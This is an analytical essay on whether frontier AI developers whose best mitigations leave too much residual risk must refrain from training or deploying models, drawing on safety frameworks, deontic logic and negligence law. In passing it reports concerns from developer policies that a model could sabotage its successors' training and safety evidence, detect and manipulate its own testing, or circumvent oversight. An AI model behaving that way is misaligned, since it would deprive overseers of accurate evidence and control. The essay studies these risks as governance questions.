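# Whether a duty to apply the best known AI safety measures implies a duty not to build or deploy

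## The question and the terms it needs

Frontier developers are companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. The abilities that make these models useful in science and programming could also help someone make a biological weapon or break into computer networks, and a capable enough model might act against the wishes of the people running it. Developers respond to these dangers with mitigations, which are measures that lower the risk from a model while still allowing someone to build or use it. Examples include filters on the model's answers, limits on who may use it, and security around the files that contain it. Few people dispute that a developer should apply good mitigations, but there is disagreement about what a developer is obliged to do when the best ones it knows leave too much risk.

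Suppose a developer is about to release a new model. It has applied every mitigation it knows, estimates that a 2% chance of catastrophe remains, and holds that no one may impose a risk above 1% on the public. If its obligation is to take the best measures known, it has met that obligation and can release the model. But if it must keep the risk at or below 1%, it has to hold the model back, however good its measures are.

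### Two standards

The best-available standard is a duty to apply the most effective mitigations known, so an inspector would check which measures were taken. The adequacy standard is a duty to keep residual risk, the risk that remains after mitigations, within the acceptable-risk limit, so an inspector would check how much risk remains. The acceptable-risk limit is the level above which residual risk counts as too high to impose, whoever sets it.

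A little notation makes the relation between the standards exact. Let M be a set of mitigations, R(M) the residual risk with M in place, and L the acceptable-risk limit. Let M* be the best known M, the set that leaves the least residual risk. Then:

- a developer meets the best-available standard when M = M*;
- a developer meets the adequacy standard when R(M) ≤ L;
- a shortfall exists when R(M*) > L.

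In a shortfall every known set of mitigations leaves the risk above L, because M* leaves the least. The only way left to satisfy the adequacy standard is to refrain from the act that creates the risk. Nothing of the kind follows from the best-available standard as defined, since M contains only measures for a model that someone still builds or uses. (Whether "doing one's best" ought to include not building is a separate argument.)

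Three invented cases, all with L at 1%, show how the standards diverge.

| Risk with ordinary mitigations | Risk with the best known mitigations | Best-available standard | Adequacy standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | 0.2% | Apply the best, then proceed | Proceed with either |
| 3% | 0.6% | Apply the best, then proceed | Apply the best, then proceed |
| 5% | 2% | Apply the best, then proceed | Do not proceed |

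The entry under the best-available standard is the same in every row, and would be even if the best known mitigations left a risk of 40%. But in the top row the adequacy standard is less strict, because it lets a developer skip measures that would reduce risk fourfold. Those measures may be expensive. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the extra computing needed for OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. A regulator who wants developers both to stay under a limit and to do better where they can has to impose both duties.

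A shortfall is possible only if someone sets L independently of what mitigations can achieve. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), a survey of safety practices for developers to consider, includes one possible criterion for accepting a risk, which is that it be "as low as reasonably practicable". If L consisted only of this criterion, a developer that had done everything practicable would pass whether the remaining risk was 2% or 20%.

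L also needs a scope, because a limit of 1% per model is much looser than a limit of 1% per company. Ten models that each carry an independent 1% risk have a combined risk of 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%. R(M) here means absolute risk, the total risk that a developer's own models pose, whatever others do. Marginal risk is the risk those models add to what other developers' models already pose or will pose, and it can be far smaller.

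### Four acts that a developer might have to stop

A duty to stop could cover training a model, using it inside the company, releasing it, or keeping it in service after release. Sources divide these activities differently. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), a paper on how developers could justify their decisions, separates development from deployment. It defines development as designing, training, fine-tuning and adding safeguards, and deployment as giving a system to certain users or applying it to real tasks, so internal use can count as deployment. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) has three stages. OpenAI relies on sealed test environments during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal deployment, and protection against misuse and misalignment at scale during external deployment.

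Keeping a model in service belongs on the list because the risk can change after release. The UK government suggested repeating risk assessments when, for example, a model gains access to new tools. A company can switch off a model that runs only on its own computers, but once it has published the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, it cannot recall the copies.

A ban on release alone would not address two large sources of harm. One is theft. Someone who steals the weights can run the model without the developer's filters, and the UK government warned in 2023 that merely developing a high-risk system may lead to harm if the system leaks or is stolen. The other is misuse or failure inside the company. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends that developers of the most advanced systems show that even malicious insiders with the fullest access, up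 to the chief executive, could not use those systems to do catastrophic harm. Anthropic notes that internal tools may have fewer restrictions than customer products. It also expects the danger of sabotage by the model itself to arise first within AI companies, where a model could interfere with the training of its successors and with the evidence about their safety.

Whether a developer complies can depend on which act the duty covers. Suppose that, of the 2% in the opening example, 1.3 percentage points come from public use and 0.7 from theft and internal use. Withholding release brings the developer under its 1% limit. If the figures are reversed, the developer exceeds the limit even without release, and it would have to restrict internal use, delete the weights or never have trained the model.

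The second version of OpenAI's safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework*, draws a similar distinction. It requires safeguards before deployment for a model that reaches "High" capability, and also during development for one that reaches "Critical", whether or not OpenAI plans to deploy it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet Californian and European law, has a narrower scope. Its risk assessments cover models that OpenAI has deployed externally and, only in some cases, internal use, where the concern is that a model could circumvent oversight.

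### Safety frameworks and safety cases

A safety framework is a published statement of how a developer assesses and limits catastrophic risk. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes how its members' frameworks typically work. The developer first tests whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, meaning an ability that could enable severe harm. One threshold in Anthropic's policy is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical or biological weapons. If the model has crossed a threshold, the developer applies mitigations, tests how well they work, and then judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable for further training or deployment.

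A capability threshold is therefore different from L. The threshold concerns what a model can do, and L the risk that remains after mitigation, so a model can cross the threshold and stay within L. A shortfall appears only at the last step, where a framework's wording can be hard to classify. For example, OpenAI made deployment of High-capability models conditional on risks being "sufficiently minimized". "Minimized" suggests the best-available standard, and "sufficiently" suggests adequacy. The two words conflict only in a shortfall, when the smallest achievable risk is still too large.

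By 2023, the UK government was advising developers to reassess residual risk after applying the mitigations they had agreed in advance, since these might prove insufficient. Yet its summary list ties preparations for a pause to thresholds reached "without the pre-agreed mitigations". This covers a developer whose measures are missing, but does not settle what a developer should do if it has every agreed measure in place and finds them too weak.

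*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that deploying a system in a particular setting is acceptably safe. The aviation and nuclear industries already use safety cases, according to the abstract of *Safety Cases for Frontier AI* (2024). That paper treats "safe enough" as interchangeable with posing no unacceptable risk. In the notation above, a safety case concludes that R(M) ≤ L. A list of mitigations does not establish that conclusion, and no sound argument can establish it in a shortfall.

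Frontier developers have only begun to work this way. In September 2026, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. It called full safety cases an aspiration, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability. Bu Shuqing described the procedure in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report for a Chinese financial news site. Someone outside the training team looks for holes in the argument and writes a dissent. Senior leaders then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. If a new problem, such as a security flaw, might invalidate the case, the company starts its plan to pause the affected training.

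### What the developer knows

The developer in the opening example knows that its mitigations are insufficient, or at least believes it firmly enough to state a number. Real developers will usually be less certain. They may suspect, based on some evidence, that their mitigations are insufficient, or they may have no particular evidence of failure but be unable to show that the mitigations are sufficient.

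In August 2026, OpenAI had a suspicion about a model's capability rather than about its own safeguards. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported "preliminary evidence" that Astra, a model the company had not yet released, might meet the *Preparedness Framework*'s Critical threshold for cyberattack. Constantin reported the same month that OpenAI was rewriting the framework, so the version with that threshold may no longer be current.

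A developer can be over the 1% limit without proof that its mitigations are flawed. Suppose it thinks there is an 80% chance that they work as designed and leave a risk of 0.1%, and a 20% chance that attackers can get round them, which would leave a risk of 6%. The most likely risk is a tenth of the limit, but the overall risk is 0.8 × 0.1% + 0.2 × 6%, or 1.28%. If R(M) is the developer's overall estimate, including its doubts about its mitigations, it is already in breach. A rule that applied only to proven defects would allow it to go ahead.

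When nobody has shown the mitigations to be either sufficient or insufficient, the outcome depends on who carries the burden of proof. The developer must stop if it has to produce a convincing safety case first, but it can proceed if a regulator must first show that the model is dangerous. This lack of proof either way may be the most common of the three states, because the tests are weak. The UK government thought it unlikely that any set of predefined tests could detect all the identified risks reliably enough, and Anthropic warns that models may become increasingly able to detect and manipulate the testing.

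### Whether a shortfall could really happen

The Frontier Model Forum lists many weaknesses in the mitigations its own members use. Developers can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, but further training on a few dozen harmful examples can sometimes undo this. "Unlearning", which tries to delete dangerous knowledge from a finished model, may be reversible with a small dataset. Filtering dangerous material out of the training data can also fail, since a model may piece the knowledge together from harmless sources. Developers layer these measures because each has weaknesses. Layering helps, but it doesn't justify assuming that R(M*) will always be below L.

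Anthropic does not promise that the best known measures will make its most advanced systems safe enough. Its highest capability threshold covers systems that could replace its entire research staff at competitive cost, or that dramatically speed up AI progress. Anthropic writes that it "cannot unilaterally make guarantees about the safety level of AI this advanced". This is weaker than an admission that the risk will be too high, and the word "unilaterally" suggests that part of the difficulty lies with other developers. Anthropic does expect to lead the industry in practices that reduce risk, but a company could do better than all its peers and still leave the risk too high.

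OpenAI has gone further on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman warned that even if the company built perfectly aligned AI, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". They proposed that developers demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each new capability threshold, which is an adequacy standard. Faisal (2026) observed in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* that they gave no number for the first threshold and did not say who would set it. OpenAI's earlier statement, *AI progress and recommendations*, says that nobody should deploy superintelligent systems without being able to align and control them robustly, and that this "requires more technical work". On that account, a developer that had such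 a system before the work was done would be in a shortfall.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is more hopeful. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) grants that the risk can never be zero but thinks the right choices can make it very small. He believes it is possible to build AI safely and adds that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz doubts that good practice will be enough. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) calls the level of safety that Anthropic holds up for rivals to match "woefully inadequate". Neither gives a figure for R(M*) or L in these passages, so it is hard to tell how much they disagree about the size of the risk and how much about the amount of risk that anyone may impose.

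Timing also matters, because the best known mitigations improve while models do. In September, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that developers must slow the growth of capabilities so that risk prevention can keep up. On November 30, Ortutay reported in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) that Anthropic had put off training its next model by at least six weeks. The company had decided to require "a higher standard of alignment and security than we had at that time", in the words of Amodei's essay, quoted by StanislavKrym in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026). Either standard could justify that delay. Anthropic may have known of better measures and needed the weeks to install them, as the best-available standard would require. But if the best measures it can have ready by January still fall below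 the level it now requires, it will be in a shortfall in the strict sense before it has trained the model.

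## Whether doing one's best includes the option of not building

A developer that says it has done its best to protect the public had one more option all along, which was not to build the model. The best-available standard leaves that option out. A critic may suspect that this is a trick of wording, and can argue as follows:

1. A developer must take the safest course open to it.
2. Not building is open to it.
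3. Not building is safer than any way of building.
4. Therefore the developer must not build.

It is doubtful that a developer must take the safest course open to it. But if that demand is accepted, and risk means absolute risk, a duty not to build does follow, because a private company is normally free not to build and a model it never makes poses no risk. The claim that others will build anyway concerns marginal risk.

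Nobody could live by that rule. A bus company that trains its drivers and checks its brakes will still injure more people than a company that runs no buses. For AI, the rule forbids building in all three rows of the earlier table, including the row where the best mitigations leave a risk of 0.2%, below the limit of 1%. It would forbid building even if the risk were one in a billion. Mitigations would also be pointless, because a developer that followed the rule would never have a model to apply them to.

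A defender could replace "safest" with "best, counting benefits as well as risks", which would let the buses run again. But someone would then have to decide how much risk the benefits justify. That amount is an acceptable-risk limit, even if it differs from one model to the next, and once it is set, the appeal to best efforts adds nothing to the decision.

A usable best-available standard therefore has to take the activity as given and cover only how a developer carries it out. Jackson and Pargetter (1986), in *Oughts, options, and actualism*, made the general point that the right set of options depends on the question, in a passage quoted in the blog post *The Stakes of the Actualism-Possibilism Dispute* (2009). Deciding how to build a model means comparing mitigations, while deciding whether to build it means comparing building with not building. A developer can answer the first question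 perfectly without having considered the second.

The duty's requirements still depend on how the activity is described. If the activity is training a model that can do a skilled chemist's work, then training a weaker model is a different activity. A narrow description like this lets a developer choose the most dangerous design and then guard it well. If the activity is helping chemists, the weaker model counts as a mitigation, and perhaps the best one. But if the purpose is described broadly enough, the safest way to serve it is a model that does almost nothing, which is again an argument for not building.

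### Why a rule about how to build gives no permission to build

"If you build, build as safely as you can" is a conditional duty. Another, from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox*, is that you must pay a fine if you do not return your library books by the due date. Paying the fine is right, but it does not show that the library allowed you to keep the books. Philosophers call such a duty contrary-to-duty because it applies only to someone who has already broken another duty.

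Whether the duty to build safely is of this kind depends on whether building is wrong, which is the point in dispute. Logicians write O(q/p) for "if p, then it ought to be that q". On an early account described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic*, O(q/p) is true when the best situations in which p holds are all situations in which q holds. Suppose a developer can refrain, build carefully or build carelessly, and consider two rankings of those options:

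| | Best | Second | Worst | "If you build, build carefully" | May the developer build? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking A | Build carefully | Refrain | Build carelessly | True | Yes |
| Ranking B | Refrain | Build carefully | Build carelessly | True | No |

The conditional duty holds under both rankings, because careful building ranks above careless building in each. A developer's fulfilling this duty is therefore not evidence about which ranking is correct.

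Options also have to be ranked with their risks included, or the ranking will favour whichever has the best possible outcome, however unlikely. The logician John Horty imagined a man who can keep his $5 or gamble it. If he gambles, he may win another $5 or lose what he has. The best outcome is that he gambles and wins, but it does not follow that he ought to gamble. Similarly, the best future might be one in which a developer builds and nothing goes wrong, but that alone does not mean the developer ought to build.

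In 1963 Roderick Chisholm showed how badly the simplest logic of obligation copes with conditional duties. He gave four sentences:

1. Jones ought to go and help his neighbours.
2. It ought to be that if Jones goes, he tells them he is coming.
3. If Jones does not go, he ought not to tell them he is coming.
4. Jones does not go.

All four can be true together, and none seems to follow from the others. Standard deontic logic, the basic formal system in the field, treats "if" as a material conditional, which is false only when its first half is true and its second half is false. Jones ought to go, and he ought to tell them if he goes, so the system derives that he ought to tell them. He does not go, and if he does not go he ought not to tell them, so the system also derives that he ought not to tell them. Because the system rules out conflicting duties, these two conclusions contradict each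 other.

Moving the "ought" does not help, because a material conditional is true whenever its first half is false. If the third sentence becomes "it ought to be that if Jones does not go, he does not tell", it follows trivially from his duty to go, since he goes in every ideal situation. If the second becomes "if Jones goes, he ought to tell", it follows trivially from the fact that he does not go.

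The developer can be put in Jones's place. It ought not to train a certain model. It ought to be that if the developer does not train the model, it spends nothing on guarding the weights, since there will be none. If it does train the model, it ought to guard the weights. But the developer trains the model anyway. Any sensible observer would conclude that it has broken its duty not to train and now has a duty to guard the weights, but the simple system implies both a duty to pay for guarding them and a duty not to.

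Loewer and Belzer explain in *Dyadic Deontic Detachment* that many took the puzzle to show that conditional duty needs its own symbol, such as O(q/p). That leaves open when a conditional duty becomes unconditional. Under "factual detachment", it does so as soon as the condition is true, so someone who is building has an unconditional duty to build carefully. Under "deontic detachment", it does so when the condition is itself a duty, so someone who ought to refrain also ought to do whatever goes with refraining. Accepting both without limits brings back Chisholm's contradiction. Thomason argues that the puzzle has no single solution because it contains several separate problems.

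### The gentle murderer

Factual detachment suits a developer that regards its decision to build as made. James Forrester showed in 1984 where it can lead. Joaquin (2023), in *The Simplest Solution to the Deepest Paradox of Deontic Logic*, sets out the derivation in eight steps, which in plainer words are:

1. Smith ought not to murder Jones.
2. It ought to be that if Smith murders Jones, he does it gently.
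3. So if Smith murders Jones, he ought to murder him gently.
4. Smith does murder Jones.
5. So Smith ought to murder Jones gently.
6. If Smith murders Jones gently, he murders Jones.
7. So Smith ought to murder Jones.
8. So Smith both ought and ought not to murder Jones.

Step 3 uses the principle that a duty to make "if A, then B" true gives rise to a duty to do B once A holds. Step 7 uses "inheritance", the principle that anyone who ought to do something ought to do everything it entails. Step 8 relies on the principle that duties cannot conflict.

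The murder in this example could be replaced with building a model above the acceptable-risk limit. The argument would then be that the developer is going to build the model, so it ought to build it carefully, and since building it carefully is still building it, the developer ought to build it. Few developers would say this aloud. The same faulty steps lie behind the more tempting thought that careful building must at least be allowed because duty requires it.

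Joaquin finds no consensus on which step to reject. Forrester suspected inheritance, which causes trouble elsewhere too. It turns a duty to post a letter into a duty to post it or burn it, which one could satisfy by burning it. Joaquin argues that duties attach to commands, such as "Stop", and not to descriptions of what people do. If so, the fact that a gentle murder is a murder does not turn a duty to murder gently into a duty to murder.

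The remedy that helps most with developers is a restricted form of factual detachment, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in which a conditional duty becomes unconditional only once its condition is settled, for example because nobody can alter it any more. Smith can refrain right up to the act, so step 5 never follows. Similarly, a developer planning a training run can still cancel it, so any duty that depends on the run going ahead remains conditional. Once the developer has published the weights, it cannot take them back, and its duty to limit the damage becomes unconditional. That duty does not support the decision to publish. Training a model also doesn't settle whether the developer will release it, so each of the four acts that a developer might have to stop needs its own justification.

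José Carmo and Andrew Jones proposed a more lenient view of what counts as settled. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they separate what is settled given the agent's own decisions from what would be settled whatever the agent decided. Someone who has decided to break a promise "actually" ought to apologise and "ideally" ought to keep the promise. A developer that has decided to build could likewise say that its actual duty is to build carefully, but it would still be violating its ideal duty. It seems right to object, as the encyclopedia does, that "ought" has the same meaning in both sentences and that the duty to keep the promise stays in force as long as keeping it is possible.

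The difficulty is much older than modern logic. The Vedas, the sacred texts of Hinduism, instruct anyone who wants to kill an enemy to perform a ritual called the śyena, but they also forbid harming any living being. *Deontic Paradoxes in Mīmāṃsā Logics* (van Berkel, Ciabattoni and colleagues, 2022) traces a debate of about two thousand years over these commands. The philosophers of the Mīmāṃsā school took the Vedas to be consistent, so they had to find a reading in which the texts could tell someone how to do something and still prohibit it.

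### Whether "we could do no more" is an excuse

A developer in a shortfall has the appealing reply that it applied every known measure, and nobody has a duty to do the impossible. Philosophers call this principle "ought implies can", written O p → ◇p (if p ought to be the case, then p is possible).

Whether the principle excuses the developer depends largely on which duty the developer means. If it had a duty to build the model and keep the risk within the limit, the principle would cancel that duty, because no one can do both when the best known measures fall short. But the adequacy standard only forbids building a model whose risk exceeds the limit. The developer can comply by not building, so the principle gives it no excuse. Similarly, someone too drunk to drive safely has no excuse for driving if he can leave the car where it is.

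The excuse is stronger when refraining has become impossible. A company that publishes a model's weights and later learns they are dangerous cannot have a duty to recall every copy, though it may still be responsible for publishing them.

A developer might say instead that it *must* build, perhaps because it owes sick people the medicines that the model could help discover. If so, it has two conflicting duties, and one may override the other, as a duty to take a choking child to hospital overrides a lunch appointment. This argument is more serious than the plea of inability, but it needs evidence that the duty to build exists and outweighs the duty not to endanger others, and doing one's best on safety is not evidence of either.

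The second-century Roman jurist Gaius had already considered the plea of inability. He discussed a mule driver whose animals trampled another man's slave to death. The driver might plead that he lacked the skill or strength to hold the mules. Gaius held him liable in either case, reasoning that no one should undertake what "he knows, or ought to know" will endanger others because of his weakness (Digest 9.2.8.1, translated in Scott, *The Digest or Pandects*, 1932).

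Klausberger (2022), in *Is Iniuria autem occidere intellegitur, cuius dolo aut culpa id acciderit*, stresses that the mule driver was at fault for taking on a dangerous task that exceeded his abilities, not for being weak. He could be liable even if he could have done nothing else once the mules were running. Under another passage of the Digest, a porter who throws down too heavy a load and kills a slave is likewise liable, because he need not have taken on so much.

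The analogy with a frontier developer is close, but the cases differ in two ways. First, stronger mule drivers existed, whereas in a shortfall no developer has good enough mitigations. This difference matters less on Klausberger's reading, where the test is whether someone has the ability the activity requires, because a whole trade can lack that ability. Second, Gaius was deciding who pays after a death, and a rule of compensation does not by itself stop anyone from setting out. Modern negligence law has its own cases on when a person must abstain. Gaius also does not say how much danger is too much, and every mule team is dangerous to some degree.

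Gaius also rejected a plea of bad luck from people who had no right to do what they were doing. In his example, a man borrows silver for a dinner party, takes it on a voyage instead and loses it to pirates. A borrower would not normally be liable for a loss to pirates, but this one is because he took the silver where the loan did not allow. By the same reasoning, if a developer should not have built a model, excellent safeguards would not excuse a resulting accident.

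### Developers that expect to fall short of their best

The cases so far involve a developer who applies the best known mitigations. Many developers will not, and some can predict that they will not. Demanding that they either make a model fully safe or not build it may then look perverse, because this seems to rule out options that are better than building no model.

Joe Horton's *The All or Nothing Problem* (2017) gives this worry a precise form. Two children are in danger, and you can save one or both by sacrificing your arms. It seems permissible to save neither, given the sacrifice, but wrong to save only one when saving both would require no greater sacrifice. Together these judgements seem to imply that anyone who will not save both should save neither. That is hard to accept, because a child who could have been saved would die.

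The best-available standard can produce the same result. In the top row of the earlier table, ordinary mitigations leave a risk of 0.8% and the best ones leave 0.2%, both under the 1% limit. Suppose the model would do great good and the best measures cost no more than the ordinary ones. The developer may decline to build, but it would be wrong to build with only the ordinary measures. It seems to follow that a developer that won't use the best measures ought not to build, even though the risk would be acceptable. The case is weaker if the best measures are expensive, because Horton's puzzle depends on the better rescue requiring no extra sacrifice.

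Horton answers that someone unwilling to make the sacrifice may save neither child, but someone willing to save at least one must save both. On that view, a developer willing to bear the cost of building owes the public the best measures that cost no more. Theron Pummer's *All or nothing but if not all next best or nothing* instead offers "conditional permissions", under which saving one child is wrong but is permissible *given* that you are not going to save both. A developer could claim a conditional permission to build at 0.8%, provided it admits that it is acting wrongly by not using the better measures.

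None of this does much to justify building when the risk is above the limit. Rescuing one child harms only the rescuer, who has chosen the sacrifice. Building at a 3% risk exposes outsiders to a danger they would not otherwise face, so it has to be better than not building for them as well as for the developer and its customers. A shortfall also has no equivalent of saving both children, because no known way of building is safe enough.

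Jackson and Pargetter's case of Professor Procrastinate concerns future failures. *On the Dynamics of Professor Procrastinate* (Chung 2019) describes a professor who receives an invitation to review a book and is the best person to do it. The best outcome is that he accepts and writes the review, the second best is that he declines, and the worst is that he accepts and never writes it. If he accepted, he would keep putting the review off and never write it. The question is whether he should accept.

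The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* describes the dispute as being about whether what a person ought to do depends partly on how that person would freely act. Suppose a man is asked to write something and could do it, but would be too lazy to write it if he accepted. Actualists hold that he ought to decline, because of what would happen if he accepted. Possibilists hold that he ought to accept, because he could do the writing and his own laziness should not release him from a duty.

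Jackson and Pargetter, who are actualists, accept the awkward consequence that the professor ought to say no, and also ought to say yes and then write. *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009) quotes their reply that he can still do everything he ought to do. If he said yes and wrote, it would no longer be true that he would fail to write after saying yes, so the reason for saying no would disappear.

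For a developer, starting a training run is like accepting the invitation, and applying the promised safeguards when a launch date is near is like writing the review. In the middle row of the table, the best measures leave a risk of 0.6% and ordinary ones leave 3%. A possibilist judges the project by the 0.6% that is achievable and says the developer may start but has a strict duty to keep its promise. An actualist who is sure the developer will cut corners judges the project by the 3% and says the developer should not start.

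If the developer is unsure, let q be the probability that it cuts corners. Its overall risk is (1 − q) × 0.6% + q × 3%, which stays within 1% only if q is at most one in six. A developer with a good plan and a 25% chance of abandoning it under pressure would face a risk of 1.2% and should not begin. Since the adequacy standard depends on results, it fits actualist counting. A regulator has even more reason to count this way, because it does not control what the developer will do later. It could refuse permission while telling the developer that it ought to build the system properly.

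Actualism can also excuse wrongdoing. Suppose Smith would murder Jones violently if he did not do it gently. An actualist who compares only those two prospects has to favour the gentle murder. A developer could likewise argue that it ought to train a risky model now, because if it waited it would rush out a worse one in the spring. Possibilists have the better answer here, because the developer can refrain both now and in the spring, and its bad habits are a poor excuse for not doing so.

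The two views disagree much less if the developer can bind itself. The professor's sincere intention today will not control what he does next month. A developer, however, can sometimes make today's decision control the later one, for instance by installing the safeguards before training starts or by giving an outsider the power to stop the launch. It can then choose careful building now, and q falls. In a true shortfall such arrangements make no difference, because even a developer that kept every promise would exceed the limit.

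### What the best-available standard cannot supply

Each of these arguments needs a value for L, which the best-available standard cannot provide. A developer whose best mitigations leave a risk of 2% must stop if L is 1% but may continue if L is 5%, even though the ranking of mitigations is the same in both cases.

Two attempts to derive a limit L from the idea of doing one's best lead to opposite extremes. One sets L at zero, on the ground that not building is always safest, so no developer may build anything that carries risk. The other sets L equal to R(M*), which is in effect what "as low as reasonably practicable" does. The best available measures then can never fall short, and the adequacy standard becomes the same as the best-available standard. Choosing a figure between these extremes requires weighing what the model is good for, who would bear the risk and whether they have agreed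 to it.

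## When negligence and product liability law require a person to abstain

Courts were deciding how much risk one person may impose on others long before AI models existed, mostly under negligence law. This law makes people pay for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. Defendants often argue that they were as careful as anyone else in their trade.

The leading American answer to that reply is *The T. J. Hooper* (1932), a ruling by the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court. In March 1928 two tugs were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York when a gale sank two of the barges off New Jersey. Radio forecasts had warned of stronger winds, but neither tug had a working receiver. Only one company on that coast supplied its tugs with radios. Judge Learned Hand held the tugs' owner liable anyway, because an adequate radio was cheap and fairly reliable. He wrote that there are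 "precautions so imperative that even their universal disregard will not excuse their ...".

In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) apply the case to AI. They argue that American courts measure care by reasonable practice, so voluntary standards such as the US government's AI Risk Management Framework may carry legal weight even where no statute requires them. A developer could lose a lawsuit for ignoring a measure even if none of its rivals had adopted it.

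So far this resembles the best-available standard, since the owner lost for not supplying a radio it could have bought. But the radio would have helped only because a master who heard the forecast could put into harbour, as several others did that day. Similarly, a developer's tests for dangerous capabilities reduce risk only if the developer can stop the launch after a bad result.

### When reasonable care means stopping

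In *Bolton v Stone* (1951), Lord Reid said that if cricket could not be played on a ground without creating a substantial risk, "it should not be played there at all". The case arose in 1947, when a ball hit out of a Manchester cricket ground struck Bessie Stone in the road outside. Players had hit balls that far about six times in some thirty years. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, found that the club had not been negligent, because the chance of hitting anyone was so small. Lord Reid said a court should consider how likely an injury is and how serious it would be, but not how difficult it would be to prevent.

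Two years later the same court decided *Latimer v AEC*. A rainstorm had flooded a factory, and the water mixed with an oily coolant and left the floor slippery. The company spread all the sawdust it had, but could not cover the whole floor. A worker slipped on an uncovered patch while moving a heavy barrel, which crushed his ankle. The trial judge thought the company should have closed that part of the works, but the House of Lords disagreed. Lord Tucker asked whether the floor was so slippery that a reasonably prudent employer who could do nothing more to fix it would have shut the factory, and he found no proof that it was.

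Both defendants won, but both judgments allow that a defendant could have a duty to stop. They differ in how much weight they give to the cost of stopping. For Lord Reid, once the remaining risk is substantial, the difficulty of reducing it does not excuse the defendant. This is close to the adequacy standard, with the acceptable-risk limit, L, set just below "substantial". Lord Tucker's prudent employer also considers what a closure would cost, so the higher that cost, the greater the risk must be to justify stopping. The facts help to explain the difference. The wet floor was a temporary emergency that posed a modest danger to people working there, while the cricket club chose, season after season, to expose passers-by to a risk from a game they had no part in.

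Lord Reid allowed cost to count when the risk is small. In *The Wagon Mound (No 2)* (1966), a ship's crew had let oil spill into Sydney Harbour, where it caught fire. He said that a reasonable person would ignore even a small risk only for a valid reason, such as the considerable expense of removing it. The crew had no such reason, because spilling the oil was an offence and wasted money.

A frontier developer in a shortfall is in some ways more like the cricket club, because it chooses to expose strangers to risk, and the harm could be far worse than a crushed ankle. But Lord Reid's remark was not needed to decide his case, and the word "there" matters. A club that has to leave one ground can usually find another, but a developer could not protect strangers from a worldwide catastrophe by moving.

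Courts also consider the purpose of an activity. In *Watt v Hertfordshire County Council* (1954), firefighters on their way to free a woman trapped under a vehicle carried a heavy jack on a lorry that could not secure it, and the jack injured one of them. The Court of Appeal held that the fire authority had not been negligent. Lord Justice Denning contrasted the commercial aim of making a profit with the human aim of saving life. A developer that expects its model to cure diseases will want to claim the aim of saving life, but its cures are only predicted, while the firefighters were responding to a woman already trapped a few hundred yards away.

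### Care and activity

Judge Hand later expressed his approach to negligence as a formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A person is careless if they omit a precaution when B < P × L, where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it, and L is the size of the loss (in this formula only, not the acceptable-risk limit). The comparison works well for radios, but less well when the remaining precaution is to give up the activity.

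In *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980), Steven Shavell distinguished two things that affect how many accidents happen. The level of care is how safely someone does something, such as how slowly they drive, and the level of activity is how much of it they do, such as how many miles they drive. Under negligence, a driver who takes due care pays nothing for the accidents that still happen, so has no reason to consider them when deciding whether to make another trip. Under strict liability, a person pays for the harm an activity causes however careful they were.

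Let s be the level of activity, u(s) its benefit, x the cost of care per unit, and h(x) the expected harm per unit with that care. The best s and x for society maximise u(s) − s[x + h(x)]. Negligence law can bring x to the right level, x\*, by making anyone who takes less care pay for the harm they cause. But a person who takes care x\* then maximises only u(s) − s·x\*, which leaves out the expected harm s·h(x\*). Strict liability makes them pay for that harm however much care they take, so they count it when choosing s.

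Suppose the best known mitigations leave a 1 in 10,000 chance that a model causes a loss of $10 trillion. The expected loss is $1 billion. The model is worth $600 million after all its other costs, and the developer would receive all of that. One more available precaution would cost $300 million and remove a tenth of the risk. It would save only $100 million in expected losses, so due care does not require it. Yet building the model would do $400 million more harm than good in expectation.

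| Rule | Expected payment for harm | Developer's expected gain | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence, with due care taken | $0 | $600 million | Builds |
| Strict liability, able to pay in full | $1 billion | −$400 million | Does not build |
| Strict liability, assets of $500 billion | $50 million | $550 million | Builds |

The probability here is a hundredth of the 1% limit used in the earlier examples. A developer could stay within such a limit and still run an activity whose expected harm exceeds its benefit, because a probability limit doesn't account for the size of the loss or the benefit.

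Hand's formula allows a court to treat abstention as a precaution. The burden would be the $600 million forgone, which is less than $1 billion, so the developer would be negligent. But courts seldom reason this way. Injured people usually have to identify something the defendant should have done differently, and judges then take the activity as given. Shavell explains that a court would struggle to work out the right amount of activity, since it would need to know, for example, what each of a driver's trips was worth. That difficulty is smaller for a frontier model, because the decision to train one is a single documented choice. However, someone would still have to estimate the model's value, which is as disputed as its danger.

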